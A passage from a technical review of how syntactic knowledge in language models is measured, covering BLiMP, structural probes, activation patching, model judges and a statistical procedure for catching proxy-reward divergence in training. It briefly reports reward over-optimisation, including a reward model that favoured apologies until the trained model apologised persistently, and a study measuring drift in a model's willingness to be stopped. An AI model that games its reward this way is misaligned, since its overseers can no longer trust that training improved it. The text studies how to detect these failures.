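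| Model | Suites of Hu and colleagues | BLiMP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.1 | 75.1 | 14.8 |
| Larger baseline | 71.8 | 75.4 | 14.7 |
| Pushdown-LM | 74.6 | 74.0 | 14.6 |
| GiLT-PAS | 75.7 | 73.0 | 15.0 |
| GiLT-DM | 76.3 | 74.9 | 14.9 |
| GiLT-PSD | 79.7 | 75.7 | 14.9 |
| GiLT-DP | 72.3 | 76.1 | 15.5 |

GiLT-PAS beat the baseline by 3.6 points on one test and trailed it by 2.1 on the other. Pushdown-LM shows the same pattern. Across the seven models, the two scores are almost uncorrelated (r = −0.15). Each model has only one score on each test, so random variation in training may explain part of the disagreement between the tests.

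The tests also measure different things. BLiMP compares whole sentences and includes irregular verb forms and quantifiers. The other suites measure the model's surprisal at one point in the sentence, often require several conditions to hold at once, and include sentences that mislead the reader halfway through. A model that tracks structure from word to word could gain more on these suites than on BLiMP.

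Graichen and colleagues found, by contrast, that models which do well on one BLiMP category tend to do well on the others, and they infer a general syntactic ability. Both findings can be true. Graichen's models range from very weak to very strong, so general ability largely determines their ranking. The models in the table differ little in general ability, so strengths in particular categories can decide the order.

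### Trees and judgements in the same model

Models that build trees while learning to predict text make it possible to compare the trees with the model's judgements. Arps and colleagues ran BLiMP on the three such models whose trees they had examined, and on an ordinary transformer trained on the same English text:

| Model | Match between its trees and a parser's | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | No trees | 76.3 |
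| StructFormer | UAS of 14% to 26% | 73.5 |
| GPST | F1 of about 41 in one run | 72.4 |
| UDGN | UAS of about 20% | 69.8 |

The transformer, which had no trees, did best overall. StructFormer scored slightly higher than GPST, although only GPST's trees resembled a parser's. GPST beat the transformer in four of the twelve categories, including subject–verb agreement (87.6 against 85.6).

The separation is clearer in the models trained on artificial bracket languages, which all chose the well-formed string in nearly 100% of pairs of ordinary length. StructFormer did so even though at most 17% of its links were correct, so it must have distinguished the strings by some other means.

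The result changed when the strings were longer than any in training. In a bracket language that imitates agreement, GPST did best in nearly every test, followed by UDGN, and StructFormer was only slightly ahead of the ordinary transformer. The models that produced better trees for that language were therefore more accurate on the longer strings. A minimal-pair test that uses only sentences like those in training can miss this advantage.

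### Reading structure with a probe

An ordinary language model may still represent structure internally without building an explicit tree. A probe looks for it there. The best-known kind, the *structural probe*, takes the list of numbers $h_i$ that the model holds for each word and learns a single matrix $B$ such that

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the tree}$$

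In "I saw the man with the telescope", *telescope* is one link from *saw* and two from *man* if the speaker used the telescope. If the man had it, *telescope* is two links from *saw* and one from *man*. A program joins the words into the tree with the shortest total length. The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) measures how many of the reference links this tree contains, ignoring their direction. A tree for the wrong reading of this sentence still contains five of the six reference links.

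A parser can also produce such a tree, but it has enough capacity to derive the tree itself, so its accuracy does not show whether the language model had already encoded the structure. A structural probe can only stretch and rotate the numbers it receives from the model, so a high score suggests that the model had already organised them by structure. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may store the structure in a form that a single matrix cannot extract.

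Even a simple probe can learn things that the model does not represent. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. Each word gets a fixed random label, so that *telescope* might always be 17, and the probe can predict the labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task *selectivity*. It indicates how much of the real score reflects the model.

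### Do probe scores predict behaviour?

A selective probe shows that structure is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with better probe scores also do better on BLiMP. The study used 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 that predict the next word, 7 that fill in hidden words, and 4 that read one text and write another.

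Three syntactic probes were trained on Penn Treebank sentences, with trees from an automatic parser. They were the structural probe, a variant with more dimensions, and a probe that picked each word's head, so its score also counted the direction of each dependency. Each probe was then applied to BLiMP's grammatical sentences, using the model layer where that kind of probe had worked best on treebank text.

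Better models might do well on both the syntactic probes and BLiMP because their internal states are richer in every way. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that predicts how similar two words are in meaning, using only words with the same part-of-speech tag. If this probe predicts BLiMP scores as well as the syntactic probes do, syntax does not explain why models do well on both.

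They then fitted a straight line through the 32 models:

$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{probe score} + \text{error}$$

| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural, more dimensions | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head of each word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a probe score 10 points higher is associated with a BLiMP score 1.3 points higher. None of the slopes differs significantly from zero, and adding the control probe to the equation reduced the first two slopes further.

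Agarwal and colleagues also fitted a separate regression for each BLiMP phenomenon. Only the agreement of words such as *themselves* was significantly related to a syntactic probe, with an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.27 for the structural probe and 0.36 for its variant. They suspect this result arose by chance, because the control probe also predicted irregular verb forms, which should be unrelated to it. Their suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Adding the control barely changed the slope for *themselves* (0.165 before, 0.168 after).

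In three of four difficult suites on subject–verb agreement and question words, most models got the link between subject and verb and the minimal pair both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time. Two unrelated coin tosses would match 50% of the time. The match was this weak even though agreement would seem to need that link more than anything else. Within single models, sentences from correctly judged pairs seldom had better probe trees than the rest, and the difference was significant for at least five models in only 8 of the 67 sets.

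The evidence against a strong relation is good, but it does not rule out a weak one. The 95% confidence interval for the structural probe's slope, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, 10 more points on the probe would go with 3 more on BLiMP, and a study of 32 models could easily miss that. Even with a weak relation, a developer who wants to know whether a model prefers grammatical sentences has to test that preference directly.

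Interventions can connect internal states to behaviour more convincingly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) used *activation patching*, which copies part of a model's internal state from one sentence into another. "The man knows who the teacher liked" can end there, while "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs an object such as *her*. If copying one component's state from the first sentence to the second changes which ending the model predicts, that component carries information about whether an object is needed.

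In the language model Pythia 1B, the same few components in the middle layers handled seven different constructions, including questions and relative clauses. Strengthening these components improved accuracy on grammatical judgements, an effect that a probe alone could not have shown. Polarity items had no such shared mechanism. The shared mechanism took longer to develop for a rare construction than for a common one, so someone testing a model early in training could mistake slow learning for a permanent gap.

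### Right answers from shortcuts

A model can give the right answer on a behavioural test for the wrong reason. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen designed HANS in 2019 to expose this in textual entailment, the task on which the latent-tree classifiers were trained. In ordinary test data, a sentence that reuses the words of another often follows from it, so a model can score well by counting shared words.

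HANS includes sentence pairs for which shared words are a misleading sign of entailment. For example, "The man was seen by the woman" contains every word of "The man saw the woman" except for the form of the verb, but does not imply it. A model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. Models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, did very poorly on HANS. A parser or latent-tree model may also achieve good entailment accuracy by relying on vocabulary, and researchers can use a test of this kind to check.

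Warstadt and colleagues included a similar test for agreement. In "The sisters of Cheryl bake", the nearest noun is singular, so a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will wrongly choose *bakes*. GPT-2's accuracy was 22 points lower with such a distracting noun than without one, and the LSTM's was 20 lower.

*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) describes a check that works on any minimal pair. The check measures how much of the perplexity difference comes from the words that carry the contrast. If most of it comes from other words, as with model B and *Tim*, a correct answer is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge.

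A low score can also mislead. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026), a small GPT-2 trained on 100 million tokens of web text scored below 50% on nine of BLiMP's sets. Adding training examples aimed at those sets greatly improved its scores on eight of them, while adding random artificial sentences did not. The model therefore had enough capacity to learn these rules but lacked examples. But a developer who adds such examples to raise the score has made BLiMP a proxy objective, and needs different sentences to check whether the model has learned the rule.

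### How far the evidence reaches

Graichen and colleagues collected 3,074 results published up to July 2025. English was the only language in 69% of the articles, and BERT accounted for 30% of the results. Only 42 articles used an established benchmark. BLiMP appeared in 29 of these and HANS in one.

Language models do better on agreement than on rules that also involve meaning. The median BLiMP score is above 85% in every agreement category but below 75% for islands, polarity items and quantifiers. Probing studies show no such difference between phenomena, and 85% of them report recovering syntactic information. This mismatch supports Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that a successful probe is weak evidence of how well a model will behave. The 85% figure may also be inflated by a tendency to publish positive results.

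Only 19% of the studies in the review used methods that intervene in the model, as Kumon and Yanaka did. The review covers only transformers, and its search used English keywords.

### Grammar scores before and after further training

After learning to predict text, most models receive *instruction tuning*, which trains them to answer requests, and many then receive reinforcement learning. Comparing grammar scores before and after this further training should reveal any damage to grammatical knowledge, but the scores depend on probabilities, which the training changes for many reasons.

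Take a pair whose sentences have log probabilities of −20 and −23, with the grammatical one first:

| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | −20 | −23 | +3 |
| After, case 1 | −30 | −33 | +3 |
| After, case 2 | −24 | −23 | −1 |

In case 1, the model assigns both sentences a much lower probability, perhaps because it now gives more probability to helpful replies, and its perplexity on such text gets worse. It still prefers the grammatical sentence, so there is no sign that it has lost grammatical knowledge. In case 2, the model now prefers the ungrammatical sentence. It may have lost grammatical knowledge, or it may have learned a new tendency that happens to favour a word in that sentence.

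White and Arase (2026) show in *FreqBLiMP* that rarer words can greatly lower the probability a model assigns to sentences, with little effect on how often it scores the grammatical sentence above the ungrammatical one. They regenerated all 67 BLiMP sets with common, rare and very rare words. Between the common and very rare sets, the average log probability per word fell by 2.58, but accuracy in the seven base models, which had no instruction tuning, fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Accuracy fell most on rules that depend on knowing the particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive.

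The test method can affect a model's score more than the choice of words does. White and Arase also asked models whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of *Yes*. On common words, Gemma-4-E4B scored 78.3% by sentence probability but only 56.4% by this method. Both tests used the same model, so a loss of knowledge cannot explain the 22-point gap.

A before-and-after test of instruction tuning therefore needs to measure accuracy both ways. If accuracy fell only when measured by sentence probability, tuning would more likely have changed how the model assigns probability than reduced its knowledge. A loss of knowledge would be more plausible if accuracy fell on both measures. Beauchemin and colleagues included instruction-tuned models to compare with their base versions, but they ranked sentences only by perplexity, so a lower score after tuning would fit either explanation.

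The one-prefix method removes one source of confusion. A model turns internal scores $z$ into word probabilities, and a setting $\tau$ controls how confident they are. For two verbs in the same position,

$$\log\frac{p(\text{annoy})}{p(\text{annoys})} = \frac{z_{\text{annoy}} - z_{\text{annoys}}}{\tau}$$

If training only made the model more or less confident overall, the log ratio of the two verb forms' probabilities would grow or shrink but never change sign. This doesn't hold for whole-sentence comparisons, because each later word has its own context and alternatives. A drop in score that appears only with whole sentences is therefore weaker evidence of lost grammatical knowledge than one that also appears at the verb.

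Further training can raise a grammar score. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-2 before and after they trained it on news sentences:

| Model | BLiMP | Suites of Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| After training on news sentences | 83.1 | 84.6 |

BLiMP barely changed, while the other score rose by 5.2 points, so a developer who ran only BLiMP would have missed the gain. GPT-2 was originally trained on web pages, so some of the gain may come from training on edited, news-style sentences rather than from new grammatical knowledge.

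These comparisons are weak evidence about instruction tuning, and none isolates reinforcement learning. Instruction-tuned models have often been through several kinds of training, and a score for the finished model combines their effects, so it is unclear whether the reasoning models that mix languages or write garbled phrases have lost any grammatical knowledge. A reward for correct answers can change what a model writes without changing which of two ordinary sentences it assigns a higher probability. A model could therefore write "Ear illusions" in its reasoning and still assign a higher probability to "The cats annoy Tim" than to the ungrammatical alternative every time.

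## How to test a training run for divergence

Tests on a finished model can show that it prefers "The cats annoy Tim", but they seldom show what a particular training signal did to it. A developer who controls the training can find out by scoring the model at intervals and training a second copy without the signal. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down the intended target and how large a loss would matter.
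2. Choose a measure of the target that training never uses.
3. Score trivial baselines on that measure.
4. Save the model at regular intervals and score every saved version, or *checkpoint*, on both the proxy and the measure.
5. Train a matched control run, identical except that it lacks the proxy signal.
6. Repeat both runs with several *random seeds*, the numbers that fix the random choices in training.
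7. Read the cases where the proxy and the target disagree.

The first three steps belong before training, because it is easy to describe almost any change as an improvement once the results are in.

### Choosing a measure

Because linguists also buy the translation company's parse trees, the company could require that the labeled attachment score (LAS) on news text fall by no more than half a point. This requirement is specific enough to test, unlike "good parse trees."

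The target determines which measures are worth paying for:

| Method | Detects | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold annotation | Wrong heads, labels and phrases | Valid trees that differ from the annotators' | High: about 53 hours for 2,000 twenty-word sentences at the Penn Treebank's speed |
| Human rating | Broken grammar, odd wording, garbled meaning | Errors that raters can't check; habits visible only across many texts | High, and again for every checkpoint |
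| Minimal pairs | Loss of a preference for grammatical sentences | Faults in the text a model writes; constructions outside the test | Low once the pairs exist, but requires word probabilities |
| Probes | Loss of structure that a small model can extract | Whether the model uses the structure | Moderate: requires internal states and annotated trees |
| Independent metrics | Gains that appear only on the proxy | Errors that both metrics overlook | Low |
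| Model judges | Obvious faults in large amounts of text | Many sentences that people reject; errors the judge shares with the model | Low, but people have to check the judge |

Probes and minimal pairs often give different results, so one can't replace the other. Every measure also needs a baseline, such as random trees for bracketing F1, or a rule that links each word to its neighbour for attachment scores.

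The measure needs testing too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to do this for changes in a model's behaviour, such as its willingness to accept being stopped. A *null test* compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much apparent change is noise. Kaplan then applied *known doses* by training models on medical advice, with a fixed share of it harmful, and checked how the measurements responded. A company that relies on human raters could add one ungrammatical sentence to every twenty translations. If the ratings don't change, they probably won't reveal a training run that does the same amount of damage.

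### Language models as judges of grammar

Using a language model to judge sentences costs much less than using native speakers. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested three language models on 348 BLiMP pairs, each of which had been judged by about 20 people. For 19 of the pairs, at most half of the people chose the sentence labeled correct in BLiMP.

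| Judge | Agreement with the majority of the other people | Share of rejected labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Panel of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Language models choosing the more natural sentence | 93.7% to 95.3% | 9% to 20% |
| Language models rating each sentence separately | 81.2% to 90.1% | 38% to 52% |

The models' high agreement in the third row is no better than that of a judge that approved every label without reading the sentences, which would be right about 329 of the 348 pairs, or 94.5%. Rating the sentences separately caught more of the rejected labels but also wrongly flagged many others.

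Nineteen pairs are too few to estimate rates precisely. The gap was smaller in Quebec French, where people rejected the labels of 112 of 1,693 pairs. Models choosing between sentences caught 38% to 46% of these bad labels, compared with 50% for one person.

The mistakes of the models used to check labels also resemble those of the models being tested. Tang and Qu ran ten open language models on the same pairs. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the ten models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those that Gemini 3.8 Flash questioned than on those it accepted. A similar gap of 13.4 points appeared in Dutch. In one French pair, 92% of native speakers preferred *copinages* to the English loanword *plugs*, but six of the seven model-based checks did not, and eight of the ten tested models gave the *plugs* sentence the higher probability.

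This is a serious weakness in a judge that monitors training, because it may approve the errors that the trained model tends to make. But Tang and Qu studied finished models and did not test a judge during training. The judges' errors barely changed the ranking of the ten models, so a model judge may still be adequate for comparing very different systems.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A majority vote of the three models caught 11% of the rejected BLiMP labels, fewer than the best model caught alone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures the correlation between judges' errors separately from their accuracy and from biases such as favouring the first answer. Judges may also disagree more outside English. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a study, not specifically about grammar, of five judges in 25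 languages. Their average agreement was about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was even lower in languages with few resources.

### Why one correlation is not enough

A proxy that correlates with the target on existing data can look safe. But a correlation across many sentences mixes differences between sentences with differences between analyses of the same sentence. In this invented example, a parser has two candidate trees for each of two sentences:

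| Sentence | Tree | Proxy | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | A | 0.80 | 95 |
| Short | B | 0.82 | 93 |
| Long | A | 0.50 | 80 |
| Long | B | 0.52 | 78 |

The correlation between proxy score and LAS is 0.98 over all four rows, because short sentences are easier both to parse and to translate. Yet for each sentence, the tree with the higher proxy score has the lower LAS. Training can change only the tree, not the sentence, and here it would choose the worse tree both times. A developer should therefore collect several trees for every sentence and check the correlation within each set.

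A correlation across models instead shows whether the proxy can pick the better of two parsers. A few failed runs can make this correlation strong even if the proxy can't rank the good ones, so the models compared should be about as good as those the developer will choose between. Repeating the check late in training is also worthwhile, since Chen and colleagues found that likelihood ranked grammars well early on and poorly later.

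Even a proxy that passes all these checks before optimisation can fail afterwards, as in Gans's three-output example. The output that causes the failure may be too rare to notice beforehand. In a similar example from Wahi, that output has a starting probability of 0.5%, so a developer who checked 100 random outputs would have a 61% chance of missing it. The procedure therefore scores every checkpoint instead of relying on a check at the start.

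### An invented training log

Suppose the company starts with a treebank parser and uses REINFORCE to raise an automatic translation score. The control run uses the same sentences in the same order, with the same number of updates. Its rewards are shuffled among the parses, so they no longer depend on translation quality. All the numbers in this log are invented:

| Checkpoint | Proxy | LAS | Control LAS | Difference from control |
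|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 88.4 | 88.1 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 88.1 | 87.9 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 87.2 | 87.7 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 86.0 | 87.5 | −1.5 |

LAS peaks at 88.4 at checkpoint 1, while the proxy keeps rising to the end. By checkpoint 4, LAS is 2.0 points below its starting value. The control also lost 0.5 points, perhaps because both runs had stopped training on treebank sentences. The remaining 1.5 points, the difference between the control's 87.5 and the proxy run's 86.0, are attributable to the proxy signal. Without a control, the company would attribute the full 2.0 points to the proxy.

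LAS was still above its starting value after the proxy had gained 0.07, but it fell 2.1 points as the proxy gained the last 0.03.

The choice of control determines what the comparison measures. A copy that receives no further training would stay at 88.0, so comparing against it would measure the effect of retraining as a whole. Katz-Brown and colleagues' self-training runs came closer to isolating the effect of the word-order signal, because they used the same sentences but did not choose trees by word order.

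A rise in the target needs a control as much as a fall does. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic problems with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are correct. One version of OLMo 2 started at 13.5% accuracy, and its best run reached 80.0%. Without a random-reward control, a developer who saw such a gain under a real reward could easily mistake it for an effect of rewarding correct answers.

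### When to stop

Merialdo's rule stops at the first decline, so it would end the example run at checkpoint 2 and keep checkpoint 1. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes waiting for two consecutive declines in a held-out score, which would end the run at checkpoint 3 and also keep checkpoint 1.

Zhang and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones in a simulation where 60% of the reinforcement learning runs over-optimised their reward:

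| Rule | Over-optimised runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines in the held-out score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Half the planned training is complete | 100% | 64.5% |

In the simulation, training loss detected divergence poorly because it levelled off at about the same time in good and bad runs. This result supports using a separate measure, but divergence was easier to detect in the simulation than it would be in practice, because quality kept rising in the good runs, apart from noise, and rose to a single peak and then fell in the bad ones.

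Real runs often level off, and then noise alone can trigger the rule. If quality is constant and the errors at different checkpoints are independent, three successive scores are in descending order one time in six. Over five checkpoints, the chance of two consecutive declines occurring at least once is 42%. A developer should also check that the decline is larger than the noise and that the control doesn't show the same decline.

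### Testing the difference

A *paired bootstrap* shows how much the 1.5-point difference could depend on the choice of test sentences. Here is a miniature version with five invented sentences of ten words each. The table gives the number of words with the correct head and label:

| Parser | Sentence 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 84 |
| Trained on the proxy | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 78 |

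The bootstrap draws five sentences at random, allowing repeats, and scores both parsers on them. If it draws sentences 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, the control scores 88 and the other parser 80, a difference of −8. If it draws 1, 3, 3, 5 and 5, both score 74 and the difference is 0. Both parsers are scored on the same draw because a hard sentence tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared variation.

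With a real test set, a program repeats this about 10,000 times and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the differences. The range of the rest is a 95% confidence interval. *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (2022) recommends reporting this interval along with the difference. Suppose the interval runs from −2.0 to −1.0 for checkpoint 4 and from −0.1 to 0.7 for checkpoint 1. The company then has good evidence that training had damaged the model by checkpoint 4, but not that it had improved the model by checkpoint 1.

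An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that nothing changed. An interval from −0.7 to 0.3, for example, includes losses larger than the half-point limit the company set before training. When a test finds no change, Kaplan therefore reports how large a change the test could have missed.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) warns that the bootstrap is less effective on small test sets and that sentences in a corpus are rarely independent. The Penn Treebank's news sentences come from 2,499 articles, and sentences from one article share a topic and usually an author. Treating them as independent usually makes the confidence interval too narrow. One remedy is to draw whole articles instead of sentences, much as Kaplan draws each question together with its six paraphrases.

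Testing every checkpoint raises the chance of a false positive. Four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of at least one. Dror and colleagues found that only 3 of 110 conference papers that used several data sets had corrected for this. The simplest solution is to choose one checkpoint for the test in advance. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests also works, but makes real differences harder to detect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives a single statistical model that extends the paired comparison to any number of systems, such as a series of runs with different penalty strengths.

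### Repeating the runs

Adding test sentences shows more precisely how these two parsers differ, but not whether the proxy would do the same damage in another run. Results can vary a lot between runs. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, the run that reached 80.0% was one of 16 that used the same model and differed only in their random choices, and the average gain over all 16 was just 4.5 points.

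Minimal-pair scores usually vary less, but not always. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds in more than 3,000 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. Its measure of disagreement has a median of 0.020 and exceeds 0.160 in a tenth of the combinations. For models well above chance, these values correspond to gaps of about 1 and 8 percentage points between the best and worst seeds.

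Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, recommends pairing the runs by seed, so that each proxy run has a control with the same random choices. If $X$ and $Y$ are their scores, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

A seed that helps or harms both runs makes the covariance positive, so the difference varies less than it would between unrelated runs.

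Du then applies a *sign-flip test*. If the proxy has no effect, each pair's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The p-value is the fraction of possible sign combinations that would give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. Three pairs have eight combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/8 = 0.25, even if all three differences have the same sign. Du's experiments all used three seeds, so the test never found a significant improvement and could not have found one of any size.

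Du expects five seeds to be enough for moderate effects, but the smallest possible p-value with five pairs is 2/32 = 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. At least six pairs are needed to fall below it, with a minimum p-value of 2/64 = 0.031. A company that can afford only three pairs should report all three differences and not claim significance.

The *Multi-Bootstrap* in *The MultiBERTs* (2021) accounts for uncertainty from both seeds and test examples by resampling them together. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) averages over a fixed set of seeds and resamples only the examples, so its conclusions apply only to those runs.

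### Reading the disagreements

Statistics can show that the proxy lowered LAS, but not what kind of error increased. To find out, the company should collect the test sentences on which the proxy-trained parser had a better translation score than the control but a lower LAS. Someone who doesn't know which parser produced which tree should then read perhaps a hundred of them, along with a random sample of other sentences.

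Often the fault is obvious as soon as someone reads the model's outputs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model then apologised persistently, and its training collapsed.

Scoring each construction separately also helps, because an average can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose one word in 25 is a preposition with ambiguous attachment. If the parser's accuracy on these words falls from 85% to 70%, overall LAS falls by only 0.6 points. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change although two of the seven had clearly shifted.

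### False alarms

LAS can fall without any loss of linguistic validity, for example when the training text differs from the test text. A parser that adapts to web pages may get worse at news while improving on the pages its users care about. The control only partly corrects for this, because the proxy may speed up the adaptation. The remedy is to annotate some sentences from the new kind of text and score both parsers on them too.

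Unfamiliar vocabulary has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues suggest it as a reason for their grammars' weak results in German, where 14% of the words in the evaluation text were missing from the training text, compared with 5% to 7% in the other languages.

A change of annotation convention, such as making prepositions the heads of their phrases, can also look like damage. The company can write a rule that converts the trees back, apply it to the parses from both runs and score them again. Suppose this raises the final LAS from 86.0 to 87.1 and leaves the control at 87.5. Then 1.1 of the 1.5 points came from the convention, and only 0.4 remain to explain. The company should write the rule using half of the test sentences and check it on the other half. Otherwise it could keep adding exceptions until the rule hides real errors.

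Some sentences have several valid analyses. Annotators can look at both parsers' trees without knowing their source and mark every acceptable one. If they accept most of the trees that differ from the reference, the fall in LAS overstates the damage. Both sentences in a minimal pair can also be valid. In a French pair from Tang and Qu's data, the verb after *la majorité des amis de Pierre* ("the majority of Pierre's friends") is plural in one sentence and singular in the other. Native speakers split evenly between the two, probably because both are in use, so a model that switches from one to the other during training hasn't lost any grammar.

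### Damage that the test misses

A test can miss damage if its measure has the same flaw as the proxy. Kovacs and colleagues' learned translation metrics, for example, missed the same errors as one another. Wahi points out that new test sentences don't solve this problem. They can reveal that a system has memorised particular cases, but a biased measure will be just as biased on them. A thorough test therefore also uses a different measure, which can expose the bias. The new sentences are still needed, because a different measure may miss memorisation if it is applied only to the old ones.

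Kaplan argues that a judge's bias matters less when the same judge scores a model before and after training. If the judge is equally harsh both times, the harshness cancels out. Kaplan notes an exception for changes that fall entirely within the judge's blind spots. This exception is especially important here because, if the proxy and the judge share a blind spot, training on the proxy tends to move the model's errors into it.

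Test settings can also hide a change. Kaplan trained a reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased, but with reasoning on, they hardly changed until the share reached 90%. A developer should therefore test a system with every setting users will have.

Finally, a measure can become a second proxy through repeated use, even if no training update depends on it. Suppose the company tries 20 training set-ups that are all equally good, and the error in each LAS score has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On average, the best of the 20 will appear about 0.37 points better than it is. In the invented log, the 88.4 at checkpoint 1 is also likely to be slightly too high, because it is the best of five scores.

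Information about the test set can also leak into training more directly. Wahi describes *canaries*, test items with a deliberately wrong reference answer that no honest attempt should produce. A canary for a parser could be a sentence paired with an absurd tree. If the parser reproduces that tree exactly, it has probably had access to the answers, although a fault in the scoring program could also produce a match. Canaries need a separate count because including them in LAS would reward the wrong tree.

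Test data can also leak slowly, as developers keep choosing whichever version scores best on the test set. A canary won't reveal this, so the company needs a second annotated test set that it uses only once, to score the final parser after choosing it.
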